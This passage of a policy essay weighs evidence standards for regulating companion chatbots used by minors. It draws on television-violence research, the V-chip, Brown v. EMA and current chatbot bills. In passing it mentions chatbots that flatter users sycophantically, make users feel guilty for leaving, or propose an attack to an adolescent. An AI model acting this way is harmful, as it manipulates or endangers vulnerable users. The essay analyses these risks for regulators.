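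Stewart's successor, Jesse Steinfeld, denied that the report was a whitewash. In March 1972 he told Pastore's subcommittee that the evidence was strong enough to justify immediate action. Steinfeld had the same studies as the committee but applied a public health official's standard, under which probable harm to many children can justify action before scientists are certain.

The committee also identified a problem that applies equally to chatbots. Even if violent programmes cause aggression, removing them might not reduce it, because viewers might look for violence elsewhere. A policymaker needs to know what a particular change would achieve and what else it would do, and the committee said nobody could yet give an agreed answer.

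### A blocking device that few parents used

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to have a V-chip, which blocks programmes according to their rating. Congress cited studies that linked watching violent television in childhood with later aggression. It did not have to prove that the viewing caused the aggression, because the law did not restrict what broadcasters could show or require parents to use the chip.

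Most parents ignored the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) found that 40% of parents owned a set with a V-chip and that 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it to block programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) reports that only 15% of parents had used it by 2007. Among parents who knew they had a V-chip, 42% had used it, which implies that only about 36% of all parents knew they had one. Better publicity would have increased use, but parents who hadn't noticed the chip were probably less interested in using it.

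The ratings were confusing too. Only 12% of parents of young children knew that the label "FV" had to do with violence (it stands for "fantasy violence"), and 8% thought it meant "family viewing".

Technology Liberation Front's *Distorting numbers in the debate over parental controls* (2007) argues that low use doesn't make the V-chip a failure, because many families prefer household rules. In a 2006 survey, 85% of parents whose infants or preschoolers watched television had rules about what the children could watch. This is a good reason not to assume that children in homes without an active V-chip were unsupervised, but it also means that the chip added little. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, concluded in 2007 that the chip had limited effectiveness.

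Parental controls on chatbots could have the same weakness. If they halve a minor's exposure to harmful conversations but only 15% of families switch them on, average exposure across all families falls by only 7.5%. The drop is smaller if those families already supervise their children more than most. A protective setting that is on by default also reaches families who never open the settings menu.

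### Statements by medical bodies

In July 2000 six organisations, including the American Medical Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association, told Congress in a joint statement that more than 1,000 studies pointed overwhelmingly to a causal connection between entertainment violence and aggression in some children. They used expert consensus as their standard and stated no threshold for the size of the effect or the quality of the studies.

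The number of studies is not very informative. Paik and Comstock's meta-analysis of research up to 1990 included only 217 studies, so the larger total probably included many reviews and papers without usable data. Doctors can reasonably advise parents on the basis of such a consensus, because the advice is easy to follow or drop. A court deciding whether a law is justified needs to know how large the effect is and how well researchers ruled out other causes.

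Later statements were more specific. According to California Healthline's *Satcher Report Links Media Violence to Kids’ Behavior*, Surgeon General David Satcher said media violence increased physical and verbal aggression in the short term but had only a "low-level" long-term effect on youth violence. In 2020 the APA said violent games had a small, reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that the evidence did not support blaming the games for violence.

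### What the Supreme Court required

In 2005, California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The majority applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content. Under this test, the state must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and covers no more speech than necessary. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, and the majority held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

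The majority dismissed nearly all the research as correlational. That was not quite fair, since one of its own examples, children making louder noises just after playing a violent game, is the kind of result that comes from an experiment. Its better objection was that such effects are small and brief.

The majority also used the similarity between games and television against California. The psychologist Craig Anderson had testified in another case that the two had effects of about the same size. The justices reasoned that if this was true, the state had no good explanation for restricting games but not Saturday morning cartoons. A state that used television research to defend a ban on violent role-play with chatbots would face the same argument, because stronger evidence that chatbots and television have similar effects would make it harder to justify restricting only chatbots.

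California had argued that games were different because players take part in the violence. The majority called this a difference of degree and noted that children had been choosing the plots of adventure books since at least 1969. Justice Samuel Alito, who thought the law was too vague, warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. His warning applies more strongly to a chatbot that replies to a real plan for revenge than it did to games.

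### Rules on design and rules on content

A law that applies regardless of what a chatbot writes usually must pass an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. In *Turner Broadcasting*, a case about cable television, the Supreme Court let Congress rely on a reasonable prediction when the evidence was mixed. A state could therefore defend a ban on late-night notifications to minors with less proof than it would need to ban the 13-year-old's gang story.

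The distinction between design and content is less clear for chatbots than for television, because many of a chatbot's design features consist of words. A law against making users feel guilty for leaving targets a way of prolonging sessions, but a judge would have to read the chatbot's messages to enforce it. To decide whether a chatbot is too sycophantic, the judge would have to consider which opinions it should have disagreed with. Companies can argue that such rules regulate content, but it would be harder to argue this about limits on notifications, session length or how long a chatbot remembers a conversation.

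Sexual role-play is different again. States may keep material that is obscene for minors away from them if the legislature's belief that it is harmful is "not irrational". In 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, under intermediate scrutiny. A state may thus need far less evidence to stop explicit sexual role-play than to stop violent role-play, whichever does more harm. (Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all is still unsettled, and the settlement of the Garcia case left the question open.)

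### Chatbot decisions so far

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia legislative commission on technology, counts around 100 state chatbot bills this year, 16 of which were signed into law. It also reports that 16 states had passed such laws by the end of July, so the number of laws may be slightly higher. Ten of the bills that passed had specific provisions for minors.

The commission concedes that there is little evidence that design features cause harm across whole populations. It still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies have not done enough voluntarily to confirm that their products are safe. It would accept weaker proof than the Supreme Court required in *Brown*, but it would also aim laws at design, make companies disclose more and review each law's effects. Disclosure and review would help to correct a law based on a mistaken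 forecast.

Industry influence is a concern, as it was in 1969. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their key products from state rules. Exempting general assistants would leave a serious gap. The Virginia commission found no meaningful policy reason to treat them differently from dedicated companion services when people use them for companionship.

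Federal rules for companion chatbots are still proposals. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) explains that the House had passed its own child-safety bill in June without the Senate's requirement that companies take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. In October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on the competing bills.

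Other proposals differ in how much they restrict. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions. A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). The CHATBOT Act would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications. Mullin (2026) objects even to this in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

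Senators have also tried to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one that would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms but would not set rules for companion chatbots. The two chambers had not published their negotiated text by 5 December, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

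Character.AI acted before most legislators. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. The company, which was also facing lawsuits, cited news reports and questions from regulators. A company can withdraw a feature without meeting any standard of proof.

Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat for minors was a missed opportunity for research. The company could have removed the feature from randomly chosen groups of minors a few weeks apart while independent researchers surveyed all of them throughout. That would have been a large trial of the kind that is missing. Legislators could require a similar trial the next time a company changes a major feature for minors.

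### Precaution and warnings of panic

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, fears a repeat of earlier panics. Writing for the foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks and bans inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. The *Brown* majority also noted that earlier critics had blamed crime novels, films and comic books for delinquency.

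That history is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence, but it is a weaker guide to how dangerous chatbots are, because a chatbot can reply to a child who writes about suicide and a comic book could not. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and violent shootings have shown a need for effective regulation, and wants rules for conversations about suicide, better parental controls and an optional setting on each device to signal that its user is a child. The V-chip's record suggests that many families would never turn that setting on. Ambrose also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to worry about it, at least in adults.

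The psychologist Amy Orben describes a cycle behind these disputes. A new technology alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and researchers start over instead of building on their work on the previous one. By the time they have useful results, the technology is widespread and the public is worried about the next one. Television fits this pattern, since 96% of American homes had a set by the time the Surgeon General's committee reported. Orben's account, often read as a warning against panic, is also an argument against waiting for conclusive research, which is likely to arrive too late.

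After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* makes that second argument, saying that scientific agreement about harm often takes decades. It argues that parents and policymakers should presume that technologies which radically alter childhood are harmful until they are shown to be safe. This is defensible as advice to parents, even though the article admits that research on companions is very sparse. A legal rule would need to define "safe". Ruling out rare but severe harm would take very large studies, so the presumption could amount to a ban lasting many years.

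Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) compares chatbots with medicines, which take about nine years to reach the market, and supports keeping companions away from minors. The comparison is useful because it makes the company that profits responsible for testing. However, a regulator can weigh a drug's risks against its benefits for a known illness, but nobody has defined what a companion chatbot is supposed to treat. Calling chatbots a public health problem would not remove the free-speech objections.

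Both articles argue that the delay over social media harmed a generation. This again applies a lesson from one technology to another, and Brookings acknowledges that scientists still debate the evidence on screens.

In 2025 the APA called for protective default settings and limits on manipulative design for adolescents, along with long-term studies of how AI affects them. Asking for safeguards and research at the same time is the most practical of the positions, provided researchers also test the safeguards. Otherwise a company could adopt a setting that reassures people but doesn't protect them, and it might take years for anyone to notice.

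### Matching the action to the evidence

A restriction is worth its cost if

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

where *p* is the probability that the chatbot feature is harmful, *B* is the harm the restriction would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Suppose that a default overnight break costs 1 unit in lost conversations and would prevent 20 units of harm. It is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 5%. A ban that costs 15 units and would prevent 30 needs a probability above 50%.

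Evasion raises the probability of harm needed to justify a ban. If half of adolescents get round the ban by giving a false age, *B* falls to 15. The burden of the ban falls less, because everyone still has to prove their age. If that burden falls to 12, the ban is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 80%. People will disagree about these values, but writing them down shows whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much a lost friendship with a chatbot matters.

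Damages require a different calculation, because a civil court has to decide whether the chatbot more likely than not caused a particular injury. Some American courts let experts rely on population studies if exposure at least doubles the risk. If *R* is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among others, the share of exposed people's cases that the exposure caused is roughly

$$\frac{R - 1}{R}$$

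In the television estimate, the 13-year-old's chance of being highly aggressive was 7.3%, compared with 4.9% at average exposure, so *R* is about 1.5 and the share is about one third. Even if the whole difference were causal, an expert witness could not use it to conclude that the role-play probably caused the adolescent's aggression. A chat log in which the chatbot proposed an attack that the adolescent then carried out would be much stronger evidence.

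| Action | Evidence it needs | Cost if the harm is small | Cost if the harm is real and the action is missing or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to parents | A plausible process and some credible cases | Needless worry and family arguments | Children whose parents never hear the advice stay at risk |
| Protective default settings | Tests showing a hazard, and signs that the setting reduces it | Some harmless or helpful conversations end early | Minors keep meeting a hazard that was cheap to reduce |
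| Age limits | Higher risk below the chosen age, and age checks that work | Less privacy for all users, and less help for younger ones | Younger minors use products that are unsafe for them |
| Ban for all minors | Serious harm that milder measures fail to prevent; a direct causal link if the ban targets protected content | Minors lose comfort and practice, or move to less supervised services | A few minors suffer severe, possibly irreversible harm |
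| Damages in court | Proof that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury, and a legal ground for liability | A company pays for harm it didn't cause, and others withdraw useful features | Families bear the cost, and companies have less reason to fix the product |
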